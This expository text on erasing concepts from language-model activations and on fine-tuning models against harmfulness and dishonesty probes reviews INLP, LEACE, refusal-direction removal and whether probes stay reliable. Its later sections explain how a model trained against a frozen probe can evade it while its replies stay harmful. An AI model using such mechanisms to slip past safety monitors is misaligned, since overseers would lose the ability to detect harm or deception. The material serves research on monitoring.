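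Nonlinear classifiers can sometimes recover a concept after linear ones no longer can. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) removed gender from word vectors until a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender 85% of the time. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so the model may still be able to use a concept that linear probes can't detect.

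### Removal by repeated probes

Deleting one probe's direction is seldom enough to remove a concept, so Ravfogel and colleagues repeat the process. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a probe, deletes its direction, and trains another probe on what is left, until no probe beats guessing the most common class. They ran 35 rounds for the word vectors.

In the covariance example, the first round deletes (1, −1) and the second deletes (1, 1). This removes the concept, but also f and everything else, because the space has only two dimensions. Deleting the mean difference once would have kept the other dimension.

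*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on word vectors. Deleting the mean difference once hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP. INLP scored better on some measures, such as agreement with human ratings of word similarity. But deleting random directions after the mean difference gave the same improvement, so the improvement had little to do with gender.

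They attribute INLP's inefficiency to its support vector machine, whose direction depends on the outermost points of each class. In the 102-point example, deleting the max-margin direction, (1, 2), moves both borderline examples to zero but leaves the ordinary positives and negatives far apart on opposite sides of zero, so a new probe still classifies all hundred of them correctly.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even when the concept has its own dimensions and these separate the classes perfectly. A max-margin probe will still use other features if they also separate the examples nearest the boundary. The 102-point example meets this condition because the nuisance feature separates the borderline pair.

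Deleting such a direction also mixes features that were separate. Deleting (1, 2) changes the second coordinate from y to (y − 2x)/5, where x is the concept and y the nuisance feature. A later layer that depended only on y now also responds to the concept, with twice the weight it gives to y.

Kumar and colleagues looked for this effect in classifiers they had trained not to use a concept. In one task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the concept to remove was sentence length. Correct removal should not have affected this classifier. But after enough rounds of INLP, its accuracy fell to chance (50%), and it fell sooner when length and number words were more strongly correlated.

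Stopping early made a different problem worse. When the two labels agreed in 80% of examples, the classifier hardly responded to sentence length before the removal. At the round where its accuracy first dropped, changing a sentence's length moved its output by about 25 percentage points. It would have been wrong to conclude from the drop in accuracy that the classifier had been using length, because the removal itself created the dependence.

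They also tested adversarial removal, which trains a model on its task while penalising it whenever a probe can read the concept. This reduced but did not eliminate a contradiction classifier's reliance on negation words. There was no significant reduction in the other three datasets.

The theorem is about max-margin probes, so it does not apply directly to the mean difference. But correlated labels can distort the mean difference too.

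### Concepts that correlate with something else

Suppose that in the covariance example f is on average 4 higher in positive examples, so the mean difference is (8, 4). Deleting this direction leaves the combination h₁ − 2h₂, which has the same mean in both classes because the difference in f cancels the effect of the concept. The removal therefore looks perfect on this dataset. But on new text where f does not differ between the classes, a probe that uses the same combination has an AUROC of 0.98.

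He et al. prove a related result for concepts that correlate with a task the activations should still support. If an eraser makes the mean activation the same for examples with and without the concept across the whole dataset, it must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the concept linearly readable among examples with the same task label. In their medical dataset of chest X-rays, a chest tube is strongly associated with a collapsed lung, the diagnosis of interest. After LEACE, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

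They fix this by equalising the means within each task label. This recovered most of the linear accuracy that LEACE had removed on the diagnosis, without leaking much more information about the tube. Ravfogel and colleagues had used a similar idea in INLP. When removing gender from biographies, they trained each probe on people from only one profession. Both methods need labels for the correlated property, which someone with a few dozen examples of deception may not have.

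### Removal as a test of what a model uses

Belrose and colleagues used two erasure methods, INLP and LEACE, to measure how much language models rely on parts of speech, such as noun and verb. In BERT, an early language model, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still did not hide the part-of-speech tags completely, while LEACE removed 17. Erasure did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, so the two methods lead to different conclusions about where the tags matter.

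They then erased the tags at every layer of larger models, fitting each layer's eraser after editing the earlier layers. This raised LLaMA-7B's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older method, which also equalises the class means but does not account for correlations between dimensions, raised it to 3.24, worse than guessing each token by its overall frequency. Both methods remove all the linear information about the tags, so much of the older method's effect must come from damage to something else.

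Some of LEACE's effect may also be damage. Erasing a random subspace of the same size left the loss at 0.69, but random directions probably carry much less variation than directions that separate nouns from verbs, so this comparison is weak evidence against damage.

The forum post *A necessity check for linear safety probes* (2026) applies removal to refusal and sycophancy, behaviours that developers might want to monitor. It argues that steering tests only whether a direction is sufficient to change a behaviour, while removal tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The experimenter extracted mean-difference and logistic directions for both behaviours, deleted each direction during generation, and measured whether the corresponding behaviour became less frequent.

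| Model and behaviour | Deleting the mean difference | Deleting the logistic direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | reduced it | reduced it |
| Gemma-2, refusal | raised it by 3 points | reduced it |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | reduced it | no effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | failed | failed at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

According to the post, steering worked in every case, so a successful steering test did not predict a successful removal. Removing the logistic direction failed on sycophancy, as one would expect if the direction is a filter. Deleting the mean difference should leave no linear trace of the label, but this is guaranteed only on the labelled prompts, which may explain why it failed on Gemma. If the refused prompts also differed in style, the mean difference would contain style as well, and deleting it could leave refusal intact on other prompts, as in the example with (8, 4).

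The experimenter gives a similar explanation. To reduce the influence of such features, they delete the direction in which activations vary most within each class and then recompute the mean difference. On Gemma, removing this adjusted direction lowered refusals by 17 points. For refusals on Llama, the adjustment made removal slightly less effective.

The post turns this into a rule. If the plain and adjusted directions have a cosine of at least 0.80, the rule is to use the plain one, and otherwise the adjusted one. The next step is to delete the chosen direction and check that the behaviour falls by more than chance. Over 22 test cases from four model families, the rule found all 17 directions that reduced the behaviour and flagged the other 5 cases.

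That record is weaker than it sounds, because the experimenter chose the threshold after seeing the same 22 cases, which cover only two behaviours and include several checkpoints of the same model. Nobody else appears to have repeated the work. The post also reports an AUROC of at least 0.91 for every direction, but its results list 0.49 for the mean difference on Mistral. An alarm is supposed to mean that no linear direction at that layer controls the behaviour, but the rule deletes only one direction. The individual failures are still useful, because one counterexample is enough to show that steering and removal can give different results.

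Later layers can rebuild a deleted signal, as the post acknowledges, so the model may still use a direction even if removing it leaves the behaviour unchanged. A fall in the behaviour is better evidence that the model relies on the direction, but Kumar and colleagues' experiments show that removal can damage a classifier that never used the concept. A convincing test would also delete other directions that carry as much variation, for comparison, and check that unrelated behaviour stays the same.

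### Training a model against a probe

A developer may want to change the model permanently instead of editing its activations at every step. One way is to fine-tune it so that a probe's score for harmfulness or dishonesty falls. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this with the loss

average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z(h)) + β × KL.

Here z(h) is the probe's score, which is positive for harmful text. The first term is zero when every token scores −1 or lower. The KL term measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary requests have drifted from the original model's, and β sets its weight.

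For harmfulness, the researchers started with Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which they had removed the refusal direction. Both models comply with most harmful requests. The researchers trained the probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies. During fine-tuning, they kept one kind of probe frozen, continuously updated a second by training it further after every change to the model, and retrained a third from scratch each time. Updating needed no new labels because they ran the same 1,500 replies through the current model to get fresh activations.

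The table gives the average harmfulness of answers to 40 new harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. The group of 16 probes uses nonlinear features and flags a token as harmful if any one of them does.

| Model and probe | Before | Frozen | Updated | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral, 16 probes | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama, one linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
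| Llama, 16 probes | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Updating the probe clearly matters more than its design. The researchers chose a checkpoint from each run that kept at least 95% of the model's average score on three tests of general ability, which partly explains why the average fell only slightly. Within that average, accuracy at following precise instructions fell by 1 to 7 points in all four models trained against updated probes, while scores on school mathematics mostly held steady or rose.

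The models rarely learned to refuse. When asked how to make a bomb, the fine-tuned Llama gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other answers were empty or broken text, especially from Mistral. The loss penalises harmful activations without specifying a good reply, so these answers also satisfy the loss.

In the honesty experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B and tested whether it contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one updated linear probe and to 75% with a group of linear probes, and the answers stayed coherent. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best checkpoint using the same 100 prompts.

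They also varied the size of the labelled set for Mistral from 500 to 5,000 pairs of harmful and harmless replies. With fewer than 5,000 pairs, training against updated probes gave a better trade-off between safety and general ability than direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains on preferred and rejected replies. DPO caught up at 5,000 pairs. Both methods beat steering at every size. These results suggest that probes use labels efficiently, but 500 pairs is far more than the few dozen examples that many probes are trained on.

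The new behaviour was easy to undo. Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the harmfulness of the Llama model trained against 16 updated probes from 0.09 to 0.83. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its normal safety training, stayed at about 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. Training against the probes therefore seems to have changed the model only shallowly, leaving it disposed to comply with harmful requests.

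### Why a frozen probe is easy to satisfy

During training against frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the answers stayed harmful. The activations for harmful and harmless replies had shifted together across the probe's boundary but remained separable.

Subtracting αw from every activation lowers every score by α‖w‖² but leaves the difference between any two activations unchanged. Fine-tuning adjusts all the layers, so later layers can learn to compensate for the shift and produce the same answers as before. This shift can evade even a frozen probe with a perfectly accurate direction, because the probe's offset b is fixed.

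A skewed direction gives the model another way to evade the probe. In the 102-point example, the max-margin probe scores activations by x + 2y, so lowering the score moves the nuisance feature y twice as fast as the concept x. Fine-tuning can then lower the score by reducing y alone, as an adversarial example does. If the model's behaviour depends on x, its replies stay as harmful as before. With the mean-difference direction, reducing x is a much easier way to lower the score.

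Refitting the probe closes both routes for a while. After a common shift, the refitted probe has a new offset. If the model has moved only y, the labelled replies no longer differ in y as they did, so the refitted probe relies more on x.

The researchers did not compare frozen probes with different directions, so their experiments do not show how much skew contributed to the failure. The common shift may explain most of it. The researchers report that the updated probes turned by up to 90 degrees during training, but refitting alone could account for part of that turn. Training one model against a frozen mean-difference probe and another against a frozen max-margin probe would measure the effect of skew directly.

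### Whether fresh probes still work

The main objection to this kind of training is that it could teach a model to hide what the probe was meant to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, calls training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique" for this reason. To check whether this had happened, the researchers trained new linear probes on the fine-tuned models.

| AUROC of a fresh linear probe | Mistral, harm | Llama, harm | Qwen, dishonesty |
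|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Trained against one updated probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Trained against 16 updated probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The concepts were nearly as readable as before. Wehner and Fritz (2025) had found something similar in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*. After they trained models against toxicity probes, retrained probes regained high accuracy. Training against several different probes or holding some back added little compared with retraining the probes.

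These tests address only part of the objection. The fresh probes were run on replies from existing datasets or from the original model, so the results show that the fine-tuned models still represent harm and dishonesty in text they are given. A monitor has to detect these in the fine-tuned model's own replies, and the replies that are still harmful after training may be the hardest to detect from its activations. On the prompts used to measure honesty under pressure, a fresh probe had an AUROC of only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. Labelling the fine-tuned model's remaining lies and testing a fresh probe on them would be a much harder check.
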